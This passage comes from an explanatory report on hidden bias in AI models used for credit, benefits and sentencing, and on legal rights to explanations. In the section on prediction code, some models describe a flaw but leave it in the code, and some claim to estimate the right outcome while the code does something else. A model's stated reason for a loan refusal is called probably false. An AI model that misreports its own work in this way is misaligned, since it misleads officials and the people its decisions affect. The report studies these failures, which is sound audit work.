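Here $h^l$ is the activity at layer $l$. The length of $\mu^l$ grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Pairs of names from the same racial group produced much smaller differences. So the model carried information about race through nearly all its layers, even though its answers showed no sign of it.

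To see whether that information could affect a decision, they added it back in larger amounts, a technique called activation steering:

$$\tilde h^l=h^l\pm\alpha\,\mu^l$$

A plus sign means a push towards the black-associated average, and a minus sign means a push towards the white-associated one. When $\alpha$ was 40, pushing 32 approved applications with white-associated names towards the black-associated average at layers 18 to 24 turned almost all the approvals into denials. Pushes towards the white-associated average had little effect, whether the model had first approved or denied the application.

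Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a hidden bias that works in one direction only, but some of the asymmetry is to be expected. If the black-associated direction simply lowers $M$, pushing an approved application the opposite way should raise $M$ and leave the approval in place. However, pushing denied applications towards the white average produced surprisingly few approvals. Perhaps most of these applications were too far below the threshold, since the model denies nearly three-quarters of all applicants.

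The steering also changed the model's activity more than any real name does. At layer 24 the average difference is about 1% as large as the activity itself, so a multiplier of 40 adds a change roughly 40% as large. The control, which steered with differences between names from the same group, flipped far fewer decisions, but those differences were much shorter, so the same multiplier produced a smaller change. A control with differences of equal length would have been more convincing.

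In Qwen2.5, a Chinese model whose approval rates were as even as Gemma's, steering worked best on approved applications with black-associated names, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma. Meta's Llama 3.1 stopped giving coherent answers when steered. The experiments therefore don't establish that the names change decisions without steering, and a direct comparison of the 1,500 pairs showed no effect.

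Whether a model approves applicants with black- and white-associated names at similar rates can depend on how the lender sets it up. A second language model searched for instructions that would make the lending model approve fewer applicants with black-associated names without affecting the others. In its most successful run, the approval rates on applications not used in the search were 37.6% for white-associated names and 10.0% for black-associated names. None of the four final instructions mentioned race, but the two that produced the widest gaps told the model to consider the applicant's name. The weakest instruction produced a gap of under two percentage points.

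Retraining 5,888 of the model's 12 billion weights on 500 pairs also created a strong bias, for less than a dollar of computing. That bias was deliberate, and teaching the model to penalise names beginning with M would presumably be just as cheap. But a lender that rewrites the model's instructions, or tunes the model on its own past decisions, can't rely on a test it ran before the change.

The hidden information was harder to identify than to detect. The researchers ran sparse autoencoders on four layers, and none of the features that differed most between the two groups was recognisably related to race. The signal may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have been too small to isolate it.

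### Sentencing and bail

Hu and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on criminal sentences. They took 1,100 Chinese judgments and had legal experts identify facts that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's wealth, the judge's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial. They changed one fact at a time, producing 177,100 versions, and asked 16 models for a prison term. Where a fact can be legally relevant to a crime, as occupation is to bribery, they left out that crime.

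For each fact, a regression compares versions of the same judgment:

$$\ln(\text{months}+1)=\gamma+\alpha\,T+\beta_{\text{case}}+\varepsilon$$

$T$ marks the changed fact, $\beta_{\text{case}}$ absorbs everything particular to that judgment, and $\alpha$ is roughly the proportional change in the sentence. With 96 values to test, some will look significant by chance. At a threshold of 0.1 the expected number is 9.6, and the probability of finding at least $k$ is

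$$P=\sum_{l=k}^{96}\binom{96}{l}0.1^{\,l}\,0.9^{\,96-l}$$

By this formula, chance alone would produce 20 or more significant results about once in 850 tries. Of the 15 models in the main analysis, 14 had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain. The calculation treats the 96 tests as independent, which is doubtful because they share the same judgments, but the pattern is so consistent across models that correcting for this probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

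The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models. The level of the court was among the facts with the most widespread effects, as one would expect if the models had learned this from judgments. Where the defendant's sex mattered, women generally got shorter terms, and defendants registered as rural residents tended to get longer ones. Earlier research had found both patterns among human judges. More accurate models were also more biased, which suggests that a model learning to predict judges' sentences also learns their prejudices. None of the models was accurate enough to use, since their predictions differed from the real sentences by 65 months on average.

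Hu and colleagues tested mostly small and mid-sized models from 2025 or earlier, without step-by-step reasoning. A reasoning model from DeepSeek did not do significantly better, and newer models in their sample were no less biased than older ones. The comparison with human judges is also less one-sided than these figures suggest. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model it tested stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. Defendants have good reason to want that consistency, but a model that matches the judges' average would also reproduce any prejudice in it.

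Models' sentencing biases don't always disfavor the groups that have historically faced discrimination. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, six models recommended longer sentences on average for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ ones, mainly in scenarios where sexual orientation was relevant to the story. There is less evidence on bail. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) examined models that take images as well as text, and all but one were right less than half the time. The models wrongly refused bail to most of the people who should have received it, in all four combinations of race and sex, and reported high confidence in about 68% of those refusals.

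The way an auditor signals race to a model can reverse the audit's result. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, adapted a task from Hofmann and colleagues in which the only evidence against a defendant is a sentence the defendant said. They signaled race first through the dialect of that sentence, then by naming the defendant's race instead, and finally by steering the model's internal activity. Their steering removes any racial signal already in the text, then adds a set amount within the range that the model itself produces, which avoids the excessively large changes made in the mortgage study. They repeated the steering with a direction taken from a different set of texts.

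The table shows how many percentage points the conviction rate rises when the signal is black instead of white. For steering, it gives the rise per unit on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Model | Dialect | Race named | Steering, from dialect texts | Steering, from texts on racial identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
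| Saul 7B (trained on legal text) | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

Naming a defendant as black made these models much more lenient, dialect hardly mattered, and steering made them harsher. Cyberey and colleagues argue that steering is the more reliable method because the effects of its two versions always go in the same direction. That supports the method, although for Saul one version's effect is four times as large as the other's. However, defendants encounter the model through text, so for someone whose statement is in African American English, the first column is the closest to what would happen. It shows small effects in all four models.

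### One complaint in 36 styles

Applicants can't easily hide how they write, even if they leave their race off a form. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measured how writing style affects the remedy that models choose for a complaint. Priest took complaints that Americans had made about financial companies and had two language models rewrite each one in 36 styles, which combined age, education, social class and type of area, with instructions to keep every fact. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini then each chose a single remedy (no action, a non-monetary action or money), while a third model, Jev, gave a probability for each remedy. The main test used 1,000 complaints that Priest had not used to develop the hypotheses.

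Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-class people did slightly better. The largest gap in the share receiving money was 0.47 percentage points, between education groups in GPT-4o-mini. Changes to relevant facts, such as a documented bank error, had at least 49 times as much effect as any difference in style between groups.

Individual complainants faced a larger risk. When two style versions of the same complaint were compared at random, GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money 3.8% of the time and GPT-5-mini 6.3%. For 14.6% of complaints, GPT-4o-mini granted money in some of the 36 styles and refused it in others. GPT-4o-mini granted money in 8.6% of cases, so handing out the same number of payments at random would produce disagreement $2\times0.086\times0.914=15.7\%$ of the time. The model's actual rate of disagreement was about a quarter of that.

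Very little of this instability comes from the social signals themselves. For Jev, persona effects that appeared in both sets of rewrites explain about 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Another 47% depends on which model did the rewriting, 39% mostly on the particular paraphrase, and 12% on the order of the options and random noise. When a complainant loses money this way, the loss follows no criterion that anyone could name and would barely show up in an audit that compares only group averages.

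Asking the model about the writers would not have exposed the style criterion either. When Priest had GPT-4o-mini guess their backgrounds, it labelled 96% of the versions "young" and 92% "college", yet its remedies varied with education and class. These differences were associated mainly with vocabulary, grammar and politeness, and much less with the content of the complaint.

One auditing model flagged a material change of fact in 3.3% of the rewrites, and another did so in 11.7%. Leaving out the flagged versions barely reduced the disagreement in GPT-4o-mini's decisions, so altered facts don't seem to be the main cause.

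Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its class gap by 87%, and the model remained almost as sensitive to facts. In Jev, the same rewriting reversed the gaps for age and education. Neither system became detectably more stable for individuals, and decisions still depend on the wording used in the standard style.

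### Acknowledging a problem and leaving it in the code

A model's explanation can also include a consideration that has no effect on its work. Zhang and Coston asked language models to write prediction code rather than decide cases, then compared the code with the explanation beside it. They sent each model 30 requests for every combination of dataset and wording, 9,240 in all. Another language model scored whether the answers dealt with the effect of past decisions on the recorded outcomes.

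Without a hint, the newer models described this problem but left it in the code in 57% of child-welfare answers, 40% of healthcare answers and 14% of job-training answers. Of the 86 such child-welfare answers, 63 included a warning that the code did not estimate the risk without intervention. The other 23 had no such warning and are more dangerous, because a reader who sees the problem described may assume that the code deals with it. When the prompt described the setting but did not prescribe a method, 8.1% of the older models' answers included a claim to predict the right outcome, although the code did something else or the explanation misdescribed it.

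The models did best on job training, where the newer ones wrote suitable code in 78% of answers without a hint, far more often than for child welfare or healthcare. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did well because the job-training data is famous in research on cause and effect, so they may have been trained on many papers that analyze it correctly. If so, the models learned the right method for a familiar dataset but not when else to apply it.

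Even correct code depends on assumptions about how complete the files are. When told exactly which method to use, the older models named at least one assumption in 2.4% of suitable answers and the newer ones in 21.1%. An official who reads only the explanation would seldom learn which assumptions must hold for the scores to be valid.

### How much of a criterion fits into words

Some criteria may go unstated because nobody can state them. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a study led from Stanford, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a learned judgement can be written down. They collected 2.8 million texts along with human verdicts on them, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or readers voted for a story, and set 42 prediction tasks.

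For each task they compared two main kinds of model. One predicts the verdict only from explicit criteria, which are either short programs or written rubrics that a language model applies. The other also trains on the full text and can use anything in it. The share of the judgement that fits into words is then

$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{stated}}-0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}}-0.5}$$

where 0.5 is the AUC of a guess. For readers' votes on short stories, the stated criteria reach 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the share is $0.165/0.292$, or about 57%.

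Spangher and colleagues still found a gap in every field after improving the rubrics. They used four methods to search for criteria, refined the wording automatically, and estimated how much they had missed from how often the search still found new ones. They also looked for misleading clues in the full text, such as the time of a post, and removed their effect. Stated criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable judgement in programming, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review.

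None of these fields is welfare, credit or sentencing, so we can't assume the figures apply there. Even the "law" tasks concern patents, public comments on proposed regulations, and answers on a legal forum. Rudin's examples suggest that the gap may be close to zero where a file consists of a few meaningful facts, because a short rule can predict as well as a complicated model in such cases. Free text, such as a caseworker's notes or a letter of complaint, is closer to what Spangher and colleagues studied.

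Their measure also sets a low bar for what counts as stated, since a criterion qualifies if a language model can apply it. One of the best criteria for jokes was "virality/shareability", which would not help a comedian work out what to change. A rubric such as "overall credibility" could puzzle a refused applicant in the same way, even if it predicted the decision well.

The measure also doesn't distinguish skill from prejudice. When the two models disagreed about which academic papers would attract the most citations, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the stated-criteria model, so the unstated part carried information about what people chose. If the verdicts came from a benefits office, that part could include an experienced caseworker's sense that a claimant's story is inconsistent, or a dislike of certain accents. A model trained on the verdicts would learn either one, and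 the gap would be the same size.

### Translating internal activity into text

If a model's own account leaves criteria out, an auditor can also try translating its internal activity into words. A second model takes in the numbers from inside the first and writes a description of what they represent. For a mortgage decision, an auditor might read that the activity just before the answer concerned a low credit score, a large loan and a black applicant. Unlike a linear probe, this method doesn't require the auditor to choose a trait beforehand.

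The description also comes from a model, so it can be wrong or incomplete, and an auditor would need an independent way to check it.

Like a probe, even a perfect translation would show what the model represents but not what the decision depends on. In the mortgage experiment, a truthful description of Gemma's middle layers would have repeatedly mentioned race, although the approval rates for the two groups differed by about a tenth of a percentage point. To find out whether race had affected a particular decision, the lender would still have to change the name and run the application again.

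## Reasons owed to the person affected

A lender can rerun an application under a different name and see whether the decision changes. The applicant can't run this test, so what they find out depends on what the law requires the lender to tell them and on whether anyone at the lender knows the answer.

### When a score counts as a decision

In the EU, most of these duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or consent, it must let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.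 Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which they can use to contest the decision.

Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company can try to avoid it by arguing that someone else makes the decision. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, sold scores to lenders and argued that the lenders made the decisions. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.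 The CJEU was worried that applicants would otherwise be unable to get an explanation, because the lender had never seen the calculation and SCHUFA would not have to explain it if the decision was the lender's.

That test suits a lender with a cut-off, but it is harder to apply to welfare fraud. Rotterdam's ranking largely determined whom the city investigated, but staff then examined the file and decided about the money. A claimant could argue that a home visit affects them as seriously as a refused loan. The SCHUFA ruling concerned contracts, so it doesn't settle the point. The claim would be weaker still in Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR. DWP's reviewers don't know that a model flagged a request, so they can hardly draw strongly on its score when they refuse the payment.

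A separate law, Directive (EU) 2016/680, covers police, prosecutors and criminal courts in the EU. It also restricts fully automated decisions, but its right of access doesn't extend to the logic behind them. Data protection law therefore entitles a European defendant to less of an explanation than it does a phone company's customer.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is about such a customer. An Austrian phone company refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit too poor. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic facts "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

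A court in Vienna asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert listed the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The agency would also have to give her a list of scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. With that list, CK could have looked for people like herself who got a different result.

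The CJEU took another approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), which gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result (paragraph 58). The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either (paragraph 59). The organisation must still explain the result when the calculation is complicated (paragraph 61). A city with a model like Rotterdam's could not just send a claimant its 500 decision trees, or refuse to explain the result because there are so many.

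The most demanding part of the test is that the explanation must describe the principles "actually applied". A simple model that imitates the lender's real one describes principles that the lender did not apply, even if the two models agree nine times out of ten. A language model's own account of its decision is no more reliable. In the case of the two loan applications that differed only in religion, a lender that forwarded Claude Sonnet 4's reason for the rejection would have sent a clear, concise explanation that was probably false.

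Under paragraph 62, a national court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the case, similarly says that this "could in particular be appropriate", but neither text requires it.

Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, think the judges had in mind a counterfactual explanation, one that identifies how a person's data would have had to differ for the decision to change. They add that the right could in principle even cover a model's learned parameters if these helped the person understand and contest the result. That reading is sensible for a ten-line scorecard, whose table of points may be the clearest explanation available, but paragraph 59 seems to rule it out for a large network.

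Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise such a secret. Paragraphs 74 to 76 forbid this blanket rule. An agency that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, points out that consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weights their data.

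This arrangement at least lets somebody see the method and compare it with the explanation. CK can check the data held about her, but she can't check by herself that the agency used them as it claims. The arrangement is also slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency owed her more information, and more than five years later the CJEU's ruling sent the case back to Vienna.

### Two true reasons for one refusal

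A counterfactual explanation comes from a search for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision:

$$\min_{x'\in A}\ \sum_j w_j\,\frac{|x'_j-x_j|}{m_j}\quad\text{such that}\quad s(x')\ge t$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's real data, $x'$ is an altered version, $s$ is a score on which higher is safer, and $t$ is the cut-off. $A$ contains the changes the search may consider, so it can exclude impossible ones such as becoming younger. Dividing by $m_j$, the typical spread of input $j$ among applicants, lets the search compare inputs in different units, such as years and percentages. The weight $w_j$ reflects how hard input $j$ is to change. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a basic version in 2017 that penalised missing the cut-off instead of strictly requiring the score to reach it. The search only needs to run the model, so it works even on a model that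 nobody can interpret.

Suppose a lender requires a score of 600 and refuses an applicant who scores 580. Lower card use would have added 25 points and a longer time at one address would have added 22, so either change alone would have been enough. The table adds some invented details.

| Change | New score | Size of change | Typical spread | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balance falls from 80% to 50% of the limit | 605 | 30 points | 20 points | 1.5 |
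| Time at address rises from one year to three | 602 | 2 years | 2 years | 1.0 |

With both weights set to 1, the change in time at an address is the smaller one, so the software reports that the applicant would have got the loan after three years at one address. If the lender doubles the weight on time at an address because nobody can speed it up, the distance for that change becomes 2.0 and the software reports the change in card use instead. Both statements are true of the same applicant with the same score, so whoever sets the weights decides which one the applicant is told.

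The better reason to give depends on what the applicant wants to do. An applicant who still needs the loan should hear about the card, because they may be able to pay off part of the balance within a few months. Someone who suspects discrimination needs to hear about the address, since recent migrants have often lived at theirs for only a short time. A lender could hide its most questionable criterion, without saying anything false, by always citing card use.

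The CJEU's reasoning favours telling the applicant both. Under paragraph 55, the right is mainly meant to let people give their view and contest the decision, and advice on getting a better score next time serves a different purpose. Paragraph 61 also requires that the person can understand which of their data the organisation used, so the lender would have to disclose that it used time at address. Paragraph 62 doesn't specify which variations the lender must report, so the lender might still leave out that this input alone could have reversed the refusal.

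Applicants can also easily mistake a counterfactual explanation for a promise. It describes the model on the day of the decision, and in two years the lender may have a new model or a higher cut-off. The applicant may change other inputs along the way, for example by using up savings to pay off the card. In a scorecard, the two improvements add 47 points and bring the score to 627, but in a tree-based model their joint effect could be larger or smaller. The search can also produce a combination of inputs that no real person could have, as a substitution test can, unless someone defines $A$ carefully.

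### Newer rights in the EU

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation even when a decision isn't "solely" automated. It covers decisions that a deployer, the organisation using the system, bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits, along with some uses by police and courts. Article 86 can therefore still apply when an official reads the score and then decides, although the official's involvement might take the case outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

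The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. Bauer and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify how "the role of the AI system" differs from the GDPR's "logic involved", and they read Article 86 as a backstop for cases that might otherwise escape scrutiny. A bare answer ("the model flagged you and an officer agreed") would describe the system's role, but it probably wouldn't cover the main elements of the decision, because the officer may have agreed on the basis of the flag.

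It is unclear when the right in Article 86 begins to apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk uses such as credit assessment and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission had proposed to postpone the chapter that defines and regulates high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so a lawyer could argue that the right has existed since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, which are defined in the chapter the Commission wanted to postpone, so it would be risky for a refused applicant to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

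Borrowers have a stronger right that is already in force. Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, lets a consumer demand human intervention whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing. The applicant with 580 points therefore doesn't have to prove that the score decided the outcome. The intervention includes a clear explanation of the assessment, of the logic and risks of the automated processing, and of its effect on the decision. The consumer can also ask the lender to review the decision.

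In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new version would drop the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions and say instead that organisations may automate a decision only in the three permitted cases. It would also let a lender treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

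The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have resisted the first change more than the second. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft from June, restored the wording about a right. But under the explanatory text in the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, a lender could still automate a decision even if a human could take it. If that wording survives, the contract exception would cover most consumer lending, and borrowers would depend more on the right to an explanation.

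A less prominent amendment could weaken that right. People usually get an explanation by making an access request under Article 15, and the Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests made "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A lender might then have been able to refuse a request from a rejected borrower who was collecting evidence for a discrimination claim. The Council's June draft instead requires the organisation to show that the person making the request had an abusive intention.

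None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should have its own in February. The two must then negotiate a common text. Until they finish, Article 22 applies as the CJEU has interpreted it.

### Adverse action notices in the United States

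In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers credit refusals by both people and software, so an applicant doesn't have to show that a machine made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days to send the applicant an "adverse action notice". The notice must state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to ask for them. A statement that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

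The official commentary on Regulation B advises lenders that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must give reasons it actually considered and may not leave out a principal one, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the person. The applicant with 580 points might read "proportion of balances to credit limits too high" and "length of residence" without learning how much either mattered.

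The commentary allows several methods for picking the reasons from a scorecard. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and another compares them with the average among all applicants. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average become the reasons. The numbers below are invented.

| Factor | This applicant | People who just passed | All applicants |
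|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 30 | 48 | 52 |
| Time at address | 20 | 41 | 35 |
| Everything else | 530 | 515 | 508 |
| Total | 580 | 604 | 595 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 21 points short on time at address and 18 short on card use. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 15 and 22, so card use becomes the larger one. This does little harm here because both factors fit in the notice. In a model with dozens of inputs, the choice of comparison group can determine which factor ranks fourth and which ranks fifth, and the notice will probably leave out the fifth.

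The method extends to complex models in a way its drafters probably didn't foresee. For a model that adds up points, the commentary's shortfall is the marginal Shapley value with the sign reversed, and its comparison group is the set of people to average over. A lender with a tree-based model can therefore calculate marginal Shapley values with TreeSHAP, rank the inputs that most raised the applicant's risk, and translate each into a phrase for the notice.

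The conditional version would be legally risky because it can attribute part of a score to an input that the model ignores, as it did with postcode for the lender with two postcodes. A notice that cited postcode would name a factor the model didn't score. The marginal version avoids this mistake, but when a criterion is spread over many inputs, as language was in Rotterdam, they may all rank too low to appear in the notice. The lender has to group such inputs before ranking them, and somebody has to choose the groups.

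The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use a complex model if it can't then give specific and accurate reasons for an adverse decision. It also warned that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model. Lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A second circular, in 2023, dealt with lenders that tick the nearest phrase on the regulator's sample form. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the notice should give details such as the type of business or goods.

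Circulars are guidance, so new CFPB leadership can abandon them. The CFPB has already shifted its policy on discrimination, proposing in November 2025 that lenders should no longer be liable under the Act merely because a neutral practice has unequal effects. If applicants have to prove intent, they will need to know which criteria the lender used, and the notice is often their only evidence. The duty to give specific reasons is more secure because it is in the Act itself, and only Congress can remove it.

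California will go further for some automated decisions. Bauer and colleagues describe state rules, approved in September 2025, that will require businesses to notify consumers before automating such a decision and to offer an opt-out and an appeal. The rules start to apply in 2027.

### Secret scores in court

A person facing prison has more at stake than a refused borrower, but American courts have not given defendants a comparable right to the reasons behind a risk score. The leading case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sending him to prison for six years. The company that owned COMPAS kept the tool's weights secret. Loomis argued that this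 secrecy violated his right to due process because it prevented him from challenging the scores' accuracy.

Eric Loomis lost his challenge to the use of COMPAS risk scores in his sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned that he had received the scores and could check the facts behind them, which came from public records and his own answers. It also found that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court ruled that judges may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and that the score may not be the determining factor in a sentence. It also required every sentencing report with COMPAS scores to carry warnings, including that the weights are secret and that some studies suggest the scores overstate the risk for minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

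Checking the facts is a weak substitute for knowing the rule. The applicant with 580 points can confirm that their card balance is 80% of the limit and that they moved a year ago, and still not know that either fact led to the refusal. The warnings have a similar weakness, because a judge who learns that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know whether it is too high or too low for the defendant.

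Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The state replied that it did so only to compare him with the right population. Because the software was secret, the two sides never agreed on how it used his sex. The court ruled that using sex was acceptable because it improved accuracy. Anyone with access to the software could have found out how much the input mattered by running a substitution test on Loomis's file.

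Later rulings have favored people who couldn't see even their own results. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that withholding the full risk assessment from a man whose probation conditions depended on it violated due process, though he had seen a summary. This is compatible with *Loomis*, because both courts expected defendants to see their own answers and scores, and neither ordered anyone to reveal a formula.

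Outside criminal law, two courts have treated the secrecy of a formula as a problem in itself. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers take a due process claim to trial because they had no way to verify the scores their jobs depended on. The judge added that the schools could fix the problem without disclosing the formula if they stopped using secret scores for such decisions. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag people for possible benefit fraud. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, and the court held that the law was too opaque to justify the intrusion into private life. The government stopped using SyRI without giving an explanation to the people it had flagged.

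### What a bank could say about an embedding

A score built on an embedding is a hard test for all these duties, because its immediate inputs are hundreds of unnamed numbers. The mathematics of a counterfactual explanation is actually easier here than for a model made of trees. If the log-odds of default are $w\cdot h+b$ and the bank refuses anyone at or above $\tau$, the nearest embedding on the borderline is

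$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h+b-\tau}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The answer is useless to the applicant. It moves every refused customer in the same direction, $w$, and only the distance varies. A customer with gambling debts and a customer with an irregular salary would get the same explanation, as a list of unlabelled numbers. There may also be no possible payment history that produces $h'$.

The bank can do better by editing the original records. Suppose it refuses anyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more, and the network predicts 12% for a customer. The bank deletes the repayments to payday lenders, runs the network again, and gets 9%. It then restores those repayments, moves the salary payments to the same day each month, and gets 9.5%. Both results are true of the real model and are the kind of variation that paragraph 62 accepts.

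But somebody has to think of each edit. A history of 500 payments has $2^{500}$ possible subsets, so the bank would test only a prepared list of criteria, such as payday loans, gambling and regularity of income. A criterion that isn't on the list could cause refusals for years without appearing in any explanation. Deleting payments also leaves money unaccounted for, and the output of a network trained on real accounts may change because of that gap rather than because the lenders are missing.

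The table sets out how such a score would probably fare, assuming that the bank keeps the network's inputs on file.

| What the person can demand | What the bank could offer | Would it be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Which data the bank used (GDPR, paragraph 61) | A list of the kinds of records the network reads | Probably |
| Principles actually applied (GDPR, paragraph 58) | Edits that would have reversed the refusal | Possibly, if a court accepts a partial list |
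| Logic and risks of the processing (Consumer Credit Directive) | The same edits and a general account of the model | Uncertain |
| Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | The score, the cut-off and what staff added | Probably for the role, less clearly for the elements |
| Specific principal reasons (US notice) | A ranking of the groups of payments it tested | Doubtful, since an untested group may matter more |
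| The facts behind the score (*Loomis*) | The customer's own records | Yes, but it explains very little |

The American duty is the hardest to meet because it forbids leaving out a principal reason, and a bank can't rule out reasons it never tested. The CFPB's example about shopping habits applies directly to a network that uses transaction data. "Account activity" would be too vague, and the accurate reason might be something no bank would want to print. Revolut's network uses taps in the app as well as payments, so an accurate notice could cite when the customer opened the app.

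A bank that uses hand-made columns alongside a transaction network, as Nubank does, may be tempted to take its reasons from the columns alone. Those reasons would be misleading whenever the network changed the decision. Slope's design is easier to defend because its credit model receives forecasts that people can read. A notice could cite a low predicted chance of further payments from a main customer, and the applicant could respond with a signed contract from that customer.

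Bauer and colleagues propose that an intermediary between consumers and scoring companies produce the explanations. One reason they give is that lenders have a motive to say little, because they know that whatever they tell one customer is unlikely to stay confidential. A trusted body with access to the model could test far more edits than a customer could request, and it would have no reason to prefer card use to time at address. It would still need a rule for choosing between them, and neither the GDPR nor the CJEU's judgment supplies one.

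## Checks required of organisations that use these models

People ask for reasons after a decision, but other rules require organisations to check a model for problems before and during its use. An organisation can satisfy most of these rules without finding out which criteria its model learned.

### What the AI Act asks of each side

Annex III of the AI Act lists the high-risk uses. The benefits entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits and to grant, reduce or reclaim them. The policing entry includes systems that estimate someone's risk of offending, and the courts entry includes systems that help to interpret facts and law.

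The duties are split between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys scores from an agency is a deployer. Amsterdam would have been both for Smart Check, and Rotterdam probably would have been both for its model, although a consultancy helped to build it.

| Duty | Who must do it | Would it reveal a learned criterion? |
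|---|---|---|
| Manage risks: identify foreseeable harms, reduce them, test the system (Article 9) | Provider | Only if the provider thinks to test for it |
| Check the training data for gaps and likely biases (Article 10) | Provider | It shows what is wrong with the data, not what the model made of it |
| Keep automatic logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider builds them in, both keep those they control | Only if the logs hold enough to rerun past cases |
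| Write instructions covering accuracy and known risks (Article 13) | Provider | They may report a gap between groups, but rarely its cause |
| Arrange human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider designs for it, deployer assigns competent staff | Unlikely, since staff see one case at a time |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use (Article 27) | Public bodies, private firms providing public services, and users of credit scores | Not by itself, since nobody has to run the model |
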